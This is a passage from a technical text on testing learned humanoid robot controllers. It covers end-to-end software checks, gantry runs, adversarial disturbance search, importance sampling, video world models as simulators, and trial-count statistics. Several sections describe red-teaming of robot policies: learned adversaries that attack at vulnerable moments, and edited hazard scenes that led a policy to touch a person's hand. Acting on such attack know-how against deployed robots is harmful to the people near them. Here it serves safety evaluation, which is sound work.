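Software between the policy and the motors assembles the inputs, runs the network and sends out its commands. In the SONIC port, a small adapter rearranged the inputs for the exported network. The team had checked the software on each side of the adapter to within about a millionth of a radian, but the adapter applied the reverse of the correct rearrangement. This made the network's commands differ from those of the original by about three radians, roughly half a turn. When the adapter was removed, the commands agreed to within two millionths of a radian over 150 steps. Only a test of the whole chain could find the error, because the software on both sides of the adapter was correct.

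The same kind of test catches a swapped joint order. The tester saves the training software's inputs and outputs for one posture, gives the deployment software the same posture, and compares the two sets of numbers entry by entry. Every joint in the posture should have a different angle, because if the robot stands evenly on both feet, the readings are the same even when the software has swapped the left and right knees.

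Testing the effect of delay needs a different set-up, because many simulators pause while the policy computes, which makes the delay zero. Berkeley Humanoid Lite's *Sim2sim Validation*, a guide for an open-source humanoid, describes a set-up that runs the policy and the physics side by side, in separate threads of one program. The threads exchange network messages to imitate the set-up on the real robot. A tester can then add delay until the simulated robot falls and compare that delay with the real robot's. The margin can be small. If the average humanoid from the fall calculation, 1.63 m tall, starts to topple like a rigid rod, its lean grows by about 35% every tenth of a second.

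A network can also output NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Most programming languages treat any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN as false, so a rule such as "if the target exceeds the maximum, reduce it" lets NaN through. *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to deploying learned controllers, recommends placing a separate layer of checks before the motor driver and testing it without the policy. The tester sends the layer a NaN, which it should reject, and a target beyond a joint's range, which it should reduce to the limit. The tester then stops sending commands and confirms that the controller enters its safe state.

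The limits can cause problems. An early setting on the X2 kept every joint target within 0.30 radians of the standing pose, which constantly restricted the wrists and some shoulder joints. Nobody could see this in the log because it recorded the policy's commands before the limit changed them. Testers should log the commands the motors receive as well as those the policy outputs.

### On the gantry

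*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes common practice with the G1. The researchers check every motion in simulation first, then keep the robot attached to a gantry while the policy runs. Chekuri and colleagues add two steps. Before each run, a program checks that joint positions, speeds and efforts, the body's tilt and the motion sensor's readings are all in range, and that no other software is sending commands to the joints. They then do a dry run of the whole system with stiffness and damping set to zero. Under the damped-spring rule for the motors, these settings make the torque zero whatever the target, so a wrong command does not move the joints.

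The live runs revealed a fault that was not present in any simulator. The X2's built-in motion controller has only "start" and "stop" commands, so it cannot hand over gradually. For about 1.6 seconds during the handover, it and the new policy sent the joints conflicting targets, and the operators could hear the motors working against each other. The handover software had been checking the controller's state only about three times a second. Checking 20 times a second cut the overlap to 0.2 seconds.

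The team then recorded three motions on the gantry and repeated them in simulation with the same policy. The typical difference in joint angle was 3.88° for arm gestures, 5.03° for a walk that returned to its starting point and 7.27° for a short walk with a turn. At the end of the walk with a turn, the simulated robot's heading was 166° from the real robot's. The strap held the real robot but not the simulated one, so either the strap or badly modelled floor contact could explain the gap.

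At the end of each run, the policy switched off and, for two seconds, the software moved the joints to a standing pose without balance control. After the arm gestures, the simulated robot fell, tilting by about 85°, while the strap kept the real one within a few degrees of upright. A gantry run can therefore confirm joint order, motor response and handover, but the robot may appear to balance when the strap is carrying part of its weight. A load sensor in the strap would measure how much weight it carries.

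### Failures and faults

To count failures, a tester needs a definition that a program can apply. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) counts a failure when any part of a humanoid except its feet touches the ground. A common substitute is to end the run when the robot strays too far from its planned motion, but the paper avoids this because robots often recover from such errors. For a robot near people, the definition should also include any contact that exceeds the limits set in the hazard analysis.

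A failure shows that something went wrong but not which decision caused it. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, separate the two. They call a state safe if some policy could avoid failure from there whatever happens next. A fault is a decision that can take the robot from a safe state to an unsafe one. With $V^{*}(s)=0$ for a safe state and $1$ for an unsafe one, the action $\pi(s)$ is a fault when

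$$V^{*}(s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad V^{*}(s')=1\ \text{ for some possible next state } s'.$$

Suppose the humanoid turns towards a rug seven seconds into its walk with the cup, trips on the rug's edge at nine seconds and falls at ten. If it could still have stopped safely at eight seconds, the fault was a decision made after the turn, perhaps the step onto the rug's edge. If a bookcase had instead toppled onto the robot with no warning, there would have been a failure but no fault, and retraining would not help. The company would have to change the operating conditions, for example by requiring owners to fix bookcases to the wall.

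Jain and colleagues find faults by working backwards along a failed run and searching at each state for a policy that stays safe. They applied this method to planning and control problems much simpler than controlling a humanoid. On a humanoid, a tester can approximate it by restarting the simulation from saved moments with a different controller, such as one designed only to keep the robot standing still. If the robot stays up in every repeat from a given moment, the failure was probably still avoidable at that point. If the robot falls, the tester has learned little, because another controller might have kept it up.

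### Adversarial search

Random testing takes more runs to find each failure as the policy improves. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for the Go2, a small four-legged robot. The policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 2,800 random runs on average to see one failure, and a set of 1,000 runs would contain no failures 70% of the time.

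Adversarial search replaces chance with a second learned policy, the adversary, which controls the disturbances and learns to make the robot fail. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, developed an influential version for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Their adversary learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big]-\lambda\prod_i\|\theta_i\|_\infty .$$

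The first term subtracts a point from the adversary's score for every step the robot stays upright. The second rewards tilting, shaking and overloaded motors, so the adversary can learn before it has caused any falls. The last term penalises large network weights $\theta_i$, so the disturbances change smoothly, as real sensor errors do. When the researchers instead used the reverse of the robot's own reward, the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly but never made it fall.

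The researchers first attacked a simple walking policy with pushes of up to 100 N along each axis. Four standard push tests produced no failures in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. They also invited 100 volunteers with a robotics background to attack the robot with a joystick for five minutes each, and three succeeded. The quickest needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for an adversary with similar restrictions.

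The second target was a policy that a winning team had used in an underground robotics competition. The adversary could alter the speed command by up to 0.5 m/s, shift the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3° and push its feet with up to 15 N. No single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. On the real robot, the researchers used only false commands and orientation errors. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3° but stayed up when they were limited to 2°.

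The robot's real orientation errors reached almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, so the size of the attack was realistic. But the adversary applied the worst error at every moment, and the study does not show how often real errors follow such a pattern. Adversarial search can prove that a failure exists within the stated limits, but it does not measure how likely that failure is.

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the G1. Their adversary can disturb the robot's sensor readings, joint targets and motor torques. Training penalizes it for each step on which it attacks, so it learns to wait until the robot is vulnerable. In one run, it did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then attacked as the robot began to climb stairs. The table gives success rates in simulation under random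 disturbances and under attacks, with the same limits on both.

| Training | Under random disturbances | Under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Against the adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A tester who used only random disturbances would have approved the policy in the second row. The weaknesses also appear to matter outside simulation. In 20 real attempts on each surface, the G1 succeeded on stairs 85% of the time after training against the adversary, compared with 45% after training with domain randomisation. On slopes, the rates were 90% and 55%.

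Retraining can leave other weaknesses in place. When Shi and colleagues trained their simple policy against pushes from one side, a new adversary made it fall with pushes from the other side. Testers should therefore train a new adversary after each retraining. After the competition policy was retrained, however, new adversaries could not make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°.

Similar searches can target the upper layers of a robot's control. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) evolves simulated scenarios to find ones where an industrial four-legged robot fails to avoid obstacles. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) trains an adversary directly on a real arm, where it adds small errors to the movements commanded by a vision-language-action model. A humanoid would need the gantry for the same experiment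 because, unlike an arm bolted to a table, it can fall over.

### Mapping where the robot fails

An adversary tends to find one way to make the robot fail and repeat it. A tester who has to set operating conditions also needs to know where failures begin, such as how slippery or heavy an object can be before the robot drops it. Kim's *ROBOGATE* finds this boundary in two stages. The first spreads 20,000 simulated pick-and-place runs, split evenly between two robot arms, across ranges of friction, mass, object size and other conditions. The second adds 10,000 runs for one of the arms, under conditions where its success rate was between 30% and 70%. Both stages together took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

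From that arm's 20,000 runs, Kim fitted a formula for the friction $\mu^{*}$ at which an object of mass $m$, in kilograms, has an even chance of success:

$$\mu^{*}(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419\,m}{3.691-1.400\,m}.$$

The paper's formula gives 0.43 for a 100 g object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, but its text gives 0.62 for the heavier one.

The evidence that the second stage helps is weak. A model that predicts failures from the test conditions improved from 0.754 to 0.780, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it also had twice as much data, and Kim did not compare it with a model given 10,000 additional evenly spread runs. The controller was scripted and ran an arm, so the result is weak evidence about learned humanoid control. For safety, the line where the robot fails half the time is also the wrong boundary to search around. A parent needs to know the conditions in which the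 robot drops one hot drink in 100,000, and a search around the 50% line will place few runs there.

A controller may also fail in simulation but not on the real robot, or on the real robot but not in simulation. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a small number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, then chooses the next tests where failure looks likely and few tests have been run. Across tasks that included a Go2 following speed commands, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. Statistical methods can also combine simulated and real trials to estimate an overall success rate.

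### Estimating rare failures

A search that deliberately looks for trouble finds far more failures than ordinary use would produce, so the raw count cannot serve as a failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. If $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs in use and $q(s)$ is how often the tester chooses it, the estimated failure rate over $N$ runs is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,f(s_i),$$

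where $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of a humanoid's walks cross a wet floor, and the tester makes the floor wet in half of 10,000 runs. Each wet run then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If 50 wet runs and no dry ones end in a fall, the estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or one fall in 10,000 walks. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one fall, too few for a useful estimate.

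A single fall can distort the estimate if it happens in conditions where the search predicted none. One fall on a dry floor would have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and would almost triple the estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit this effect by drawing a fixed share of runs from ordinary conditions. If that share is half, no run can have a weight above two. They also derive an upper bound on the true failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence for a finite number of runs. They tested their method on a braking car and a small drone, not on a walking robot.

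He and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the Go2's failure rate, with about 120,000 simulated runs for each version of its control policy. The estimate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000 after further training on risky situations. In matched runs, the new version avoided 681 of the old version's failures but failed in 335 runs that the old one had completed. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a general method that recovers probabilities as low as one in 100,000 in numerical examples.

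All these estimates depend on $P$, which someone has to supply. If the floor is wet in 10% of walks rather than the assumed 1%, the humanoid in the example will fall ten times more often than estimated, and no number of simulated runs will reveal the error.

### What a clean simulation record leaves open

Physics engines usually treat the robot and the floor as rigid bodies that touch at a few points. At each point, the sideways force $f_t$ can be at most a fixed multiple of the pressing force $f_n$:

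$$|f_t|\le\mu f_n .$$

A single friction coefficient $\mu$ represents a sock on polished wood, a rug that slides and bunches up, or spilt oil that the robot spreads with its feet. Randomising $\mu$ varies the grip but does not simulate the rug's movement. Chekuri and colleagues state that their recordings do not validate foot contact, friction, free balance, motors near their limits or sensor noise. They propose checking parts of the simulator one at a time with simple measurements that do not use the policy, such as dropping a foot onto the floor or letting the robot sway passively.

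The same gap appears on soft surfaces. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) tested a G1 on a mattress, a surface absent from its training. The robot kept its balance while squatting with both feet down, but stable walking would have needed dedicated training. Household objects such as laundry, bin bags and cushions also change shape in the robot's hands, so a test with rigid boxes is weak evidence of how well the robot will handle them.

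The choice of what to record also matters. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), two policies completed 49 and 50 of 50 stair crossings on a real ANYmal robot, but the first scuffed its feet 14 times and the second 7 times. Recording only completed tasks in simulation would miss such a difference. Simulators learned from recordings by a neural network can miss even falls. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), rebuilt models predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of runs for policies that fell in all 80 runs in a physics engine.

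People are the hardest part to simulate. The push tests above apply a force or a sudden change of speed to the robot's body, but a toddler who grabs the robot's leg adds weight, pulls in changing directions and may let go when the robot moves. A tester can put a simulated child in the kitchen and check that the robot stops, but the simulated child will do only what the programmer thought of.

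## Testing in video world models, including for unsafe responses to instructions

A physics engine can simulate only objects that someone has modelled, and making a simulated kitchen look realistic in the robot's camera images can take months of expert work. A world model, which learns to predict what the robot would see next if it made given movements, avoids much of this work. Most world models that testers use are video generators. From a single photograph, they can show a cloth folding, a drink spilling or a person reaching across the table, all of which are hard to simulate with equations. But these models follow learned rules that nobody wrote down, so their predictions also need testing.

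### How a video model becomes a test environment

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a robot will put a cup by the sink. The test runs as a loop.

1. The tester gives the world model a first image, usually from the robot's own cameras.
2. The policy receives the same image and the instruction, and outputs a chunk of movements.
3. The world model takes the image and the movements and generates the next frames.
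4. The policy receives the newest frame as if it came from the camera and outputs the next chunk. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the attempt ends.
5. A person or another AI model watches the video and scores it.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, write the probability of a whole video as

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N\mid x_0,a_1,\dots,a_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1},a_i),$$

where $x_0$ is the first image, $x_i$ a generated frame and $a_i$ the movement that leads to it. Each frame depends on the earlier ones, so errors accumulate. If the model draws the cup two centimetres too far left, the policy reaches for it there, and the rest of the video shows an attempt that would never have happened. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, list objects that appear, vanish or change shape impossibly among the known faults of video models. Another survey, *Towards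 Safe World Models* (2026), warns that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

### 1X's tests for a home robot

1X (2025), which makes the NEO home humanoid, described its use of this method in June 2025. It estimated that testing every policy physically across the variety of people's homes would take several lifetimes. Its world model generates the video and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. In one comparison, 1X used the model to score policies with and without joint readings as input, then ran the most and least promising versions on the real robot. The predicted and real scores were correlated.

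1X claims that a world model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time when their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. A short calculation shows what this requires. If the model misjudges successes and failures equally often, a policy with a real success rate of $p$ gets a predicted rate of

$$\hat p = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p .$$

The real gap of 15 points therefore shrinks to 6 in the generated runs. With success rates near 50%, about 230 generated runs per policy would be enough to rank the two policies correctly nine times out of ten. Generating that many runs takes little compute, so the claim is plausible.

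The same formula shows why the method cannot certify a robot as safe. A perfect policy would have a predicted success rate of 70%, and one that fails once in 1,000 attempts would have a rate of 69.96%. Ranking the two correctly with the same reliability would take more than four million runs of each. The calculation also assumes that the model is wrong equally often about both policies. If one policy grasps cups in a way that the model renders badly, more runs will not correct the error.

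Video world models are less reliable at predicting what happens to unfamiliar objects. With little training data, 1X's model treated an air fryer and its tray as one solid piece, so in its generated video, pulling the tray dragged the whole appliance off the counter. Training on recordings of NEO using the air fryer corrected this, but the model still struggled with objects absent from its training data, such as a house plant. Homes contain many such objects, and a tester has no recordings of most of them.

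By January 2026, 1X was also using a world model to control NEO. According to 1X's *From Video to Action* (2026), the model generates a video of the robot doing the task, and a second network works out the movements that would produce it. Some videos showed the robot succeeding but got depth wrong, so the real hand stopped short of the object or overshot it. If a company tests its robot with the same world model that controls it, the test will probably share such errors and miss them.

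### The Veo study

The most thorough comparison with real trials is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings so that it could follow a sequence of robot poses. The robot, ALOHA 2, is a pair of arms at a table with four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views as a single tiled picture, which helps keep them consistent.

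The team tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions reworded, misspelt or in another language. People marked each eight-second generated run as a success or a failure, and the team then compared the results with real trials from the same starting scenes. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials.

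The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose in step with the real ones. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. To measure the quality of the ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Two policies count as a violation if the prediction puts them in the wrong order, and the size of the violation is the gap between their real success rates. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all $n$ policies:

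$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,].$$

Take three invented policies and two world models.

| Policy | Real success | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 35% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Model 1 ranks A and B in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.10. The largest violation is 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and zero for C, so the MMRV is 0.20/3, or 0.067. If the model had swapped B and C, the MMRV would be 0.60/3, or 0.20, because the MMRV increases with the gap in real rates between the swapped pair.

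Model 2 ranks the policies correctly, so its MMRV is zero. Its Pearson correlation with the real rates is exactly 1. This correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or starting height. Neither measure detects that Model 2 predicts a 60% failure rate for policy A, three times the real rate.

The team next tested situations unlike the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle to the overhead picture. A second version of Veo generated the other three camera views, and the team rebuilt the scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would affect it least, the cloth more and the new object most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. The correlation alone is modest evidence because it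 uses only four points, one for each change, and unrelated numbers would correlate at least this well about 7% of the time.

The videos also showed why the policy failed with new objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead. A success rate alone would not have shown this mistake, which could be dangerous in a kitchen if the familiar object were a knife.

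### Automatic scoring in RoboWorld and HF-WM

People had to score the Veo videos, which limits the number of runs. Jeon and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, an AI model that can interpret images, to do the scoring. They tested eight policies for robot arms, starting from images recorded for RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real trials. The 4,186 generated runs lasted 30 seconds each and took 100 hours of computing on H100 chips, or about a minute and a half per run. Scores from the generated runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard scores, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.970.

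The judge scored each run's progress from 0 to 5, so a policy could earn credit for picking up the right object even if the object later vanished from the video. With a success-or-failure score, the ranking correlation fell to 0.922. Partial credit is less useful in a safety test because the harmful action, such as letting go of a full cup, may come after the video has gone wrong.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as an aircraft cabin, a mine tunnel and an operating theatre. The scores still correlated with the leaderboard at 0.970. However, the leaderboard's trials took place in the original settings, so this shows that the ranking stayed largely the same after the editing, but not how well any of the policies would work in a mine.

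Most robot recordings show successes, so world models trained on them tend to generate successful outcomes even when the movements should lead to failure. A safety test that relies on such a model could therefore miss failures. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to correct this bias with a world model called HF-WM. They altered recorded movements, for example by opening the gripper too early, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered movements and looked physically possible. This training made the model more likely to show a cup falling after the gripper released it, rather than hanging in the air.

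They then compared HF-WM's predictions with 90 real sessions for each of six policies. The correlation was 0.983, and the predicted success rates were off by 2.41 percentage points on average. The MMRV was only 0.002, which came from a single predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90.

These figures come from an easier test than a closed-loop one. HF-WM received the first image and the full list of movements that the policy had made in the real session, so the policy never reacted to a generated image. Recorded movements can also reveal the result. If a robot drops a cup and reaches down for it, the reach suggests that the cup fell. Someone must also have already run the policy on a real robot to record the movements.

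### From a ranking to a failure rate

HF-WM's average error is small enough for choosing between policies, but it is about one attempt in 41. If the acceptance limit is one scald in 100,000 hot drinks, the error is about 2,400 times the limit. Opposite mistakes can also cancel out in the average. If a model marks five failures as successes and five successes as failures, its predicted success rate will be exactly right even though ten runs are marked wrongly.

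The runs also cover little time. RoboWorld's runs total about 35 hours across eight policies, or just over four hours each. More runs are feasible, but they reduce only random error. If the world model never generates a handle slipping through wet fingers, adding runs won't reveal that accident.

A tester can correct a known bias by running some of the same situations on the real robot and measuring the difference. The width of the corrected rate's confidence interval then depends heavily on the number of real trials. World models are therefore most useful for rejecting weak policies and finding situations worth testing on the real robot.

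### Editing hazards into a scene

Red teaming means deliberately looking for situations in which a system behaves badly. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version for robots that needed no generated video. It used an image editor to change the first picture of a task, then measured how unfamiliar the edited picture was to the policy.

1. Edit about 100 ordinary starting images to show one change, such as blue lighting or a person close to the table. A second AI model rejects poor edits.
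2. Pass each image through the policy and compare its internal representation with those of familiar images.
3. Set a threshold for "unfamiliar" so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's known failure rate.
4. Predict the success rate under the change as $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of edited images above the threshold.

For a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold marks 35% of ordinary images as unfamiliar. If 90% of images with a different table height exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

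The researchers checked the method on a real robot arm with two policies, twelve changes and more than 500 trials. Predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each real rate came from only 20 or so trials, so chance could account for much of the difference. In one example, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. Success here refers to grasping, and a robot can grasp the right object while hitting the person with its elbow.

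The method also misses anything the camera cannot see, such as whether a kettle is full. It uses only the first image, so it does not show what the robot would do. The Veo study addresses this by running the policy in the edited scene. The team used an AI model to select only scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguity, and that required both the picture and the instruction to work out the safe action. They left out requests such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those before the robot moves.

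In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand as it reached for the block. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This version of the policy had performed best in ordinary scenes, so a high success rate there did not indicate that it would avoid such hazards.

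Two reproduced examples show that the method can find real faults. The study does not report the rate of false alarms or how many hazards the video model missed. A video can also show a gripper touching a hand but not how hard it presses, so the tester still has to measure with an instrument whether the contact exceeds the 140 N clamping limit.

### Tests of common-sense safety

A cheaper test is to question the AI model about danger without having it move a robot. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), does this to test what its makers call semantic safety, which covers the many common-sense rules that people rarely state. One such rule, given in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, is that a robot should not hand a hot cup of coffee to a child.

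Their second version, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts. The first has questions about the risk and severity of injuries in scenarios based on real injury records. The second tests whether a model stays within the limits of a particular robot body, such as its reach or the load it can lift. The third uses generated videos to test whether a model detects a danger as it develops. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on rules for deployed robots, every leading model tested broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when tasks involved the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

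Google DeepMind released the latest addition, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026 with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. In these systems, a reasoning model plans the task and calls tools, including the vision-language-action model that moves the robot. As Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to a robot's work than answering questions about injuries, because the model has to act on its judgement.

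Parada adds that the new reasoning model can stop the robot if someone comes too close. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for nearby people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A tester therefore cannot count such a stop as a protective function with a performance level.

A good ASIMOV score is evidence about the reasoning model, but the vision-language-action model that moves the robot can still do harm. The reasoning model may classify hot tea as dangerous for children and still approve "take the tea to the sofa" because a cushion hides the child. The vision-language-action model then has to react when the child stands up. To check this hazard, a tester can first query the reasoning model about it, then edit a child into the scene and run the policy in a world model, and finally run a real trial with a child-sized dummy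 and cold water.

### Walking robots

Most of this evidence comes from robot arms fixed beside a table. The fixed cameras in the Veo study keep much of the scene in view, whereas a humanoid's head camera moves with every step and turn. Gemini Robotics 2 can control the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, but the Veo study came earlier and did not include it. NEO is a humanoid, but the tasks in 1X's published comparisons mainly test how it handles objects.

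The closest result for a walking robot is in *WEVO* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used a world model to train a G1, the small humanoid from earlier examples, to walk to a table and move a bottle or a basket. The physics engine MuJoCo runs the whole-body controller and computes the robot's joint positions, and a video model turns those positions into images of what the head camera would see. The policy then responds to the images.

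After training in this set-up, the average success rate on the real robot rose from 23.3% to 75.0% over three tasks, with 20 trials per task. Success in the world model and on the real robot rose together during training. When the team trained the policy in a conventional simulator of the same room, success on the real robot fell to an average of 10%. For these tasks, the video model evidently matched the real robot more closely than the simulator did. But the team had adapted the video model to each task with 20 real recordings from the same robot, and they did not test safety.

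The way the two parts connect also rules out some important tests. The robot's next posture follows from

$$q_{k+1}=f\big(q_k,\;\pi_{\text{wbc}}(q_k,a)\big),$$

where $q_k$ is the current joint state, $a$ the policy's command, $\pi_{\text{wbc}}$ the whole-body controller and $f$ the physics engine. Nothing in the generated image enters this equation. A basket in the video therefore adds no weight to the robot's arms, and a toddler who grabs its leg cannot pull it over.

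The video model also starts each new chunk from the last generated frame alone, so it keeps no record of anything outside that frame. If the robot turns away from a child on the floor and then turns back, the child may be missing from the video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a video that flows smoothly from one that depicts a consistent world, and a missing child would be a failure of consistency. A tester still needs the real robot, a gantry and a dummy to find out whether a humanoid will step backwards onto a child.

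## How many real-world trials are needed, and what they show

Trials on a real robot are slow because someone has to put the cup, the toys or the bedding back after every attempt. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, observe that most studies base their success rates on only 20 to 40 trials. That many can show that a policy works at all, but far more are needed to show that a humanoid rarely hurts anyone. A tester can calculate roughly how many before the first trial.

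### What a clean record proves

Suppose a humanoid carries a full cup across a kitchen 300 times and never spills it. If every trip has the same chance $p$ of a spill and the trips are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trips is $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the largest $p$ that would still produce such a record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot makes 300 trips without a spill, the 95% upper confidence bound on its spill rate is about 1%, so it could still spill as many as one cup in 100. A tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most one time in 20. To show that a robot scalds someone with fewer than one in 100,000 hot drinks, the tester would need 300,000 trips without a scald. At two minutes a trip, one robot working day and night would take nearly 14 months.

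Every failure raises the bound, or the number of trips needed to reach a given bound.

| Spills seen | 95% upper bound after 300 trips | Trips needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 775 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,050 |

A good robot can also fail a strict test through bad luck. A robot that spills one cup in 1,000, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing a test that allows no spills in 300 trips. If the test instead allows up to two spills in 630 trips, the same robot has a 97% chance of passing, and a pass gives the same assurance that the spill rate is below the limit. The tester has to choose between the two rules before the first trip.

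Similar arithmetic gives a lower bound on a success rate. A policy that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has an observed success rate of 90%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 72%. Vincent and colleagues published a method for calculating such bounds for robot policies in 2024. Badithela and colleagues describe its intervals as optimal for trials scored only as success or failure, but even these intervals are wide after 20 trials.

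### Hours between dangerous failures

A robot can fall at any moment, so it makes more sense to measure falls per hour than per attempt. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. If none occur in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about $3/T$.

It therefore takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below one per million hours, where PL d begins for a protective function. That is a year's work for 1,500 robots at 2,000 hours each. If a fleet ran for 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure, that would show only that the rate is below about one in 22,000 hours. The true rate might be far lower, but at one in 22,000 hours, 10,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year each would have more than 900 dangerous failures a year.

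Individual pilots are much shorter. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would be enough time to show only that they happen less than about once every 420 hours. BMW had also put up extra safety barriers, so the pilot is weak evidence about the same robot working beside people.

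Engineers calculate a performance level from the failure rates of the components, how the circuit duplicates them and the share of faults it detects. They do not run the machine for millions of hours to establish it. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network, so trials are the main source of a failure rate for the policy itself.

### Telling two policies apart

A developer who has retrained a policy wants to know whether the new version is better. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of trials needed for each version is roughly

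$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The formula's constants set a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal policies and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90% takes 196 trials of each policy. Halving the gap, to 85% and 90%, raises that to about 680. With only 20 trials each, the 80% policy will do at least as well as the 90% policy about a quarter of the time.

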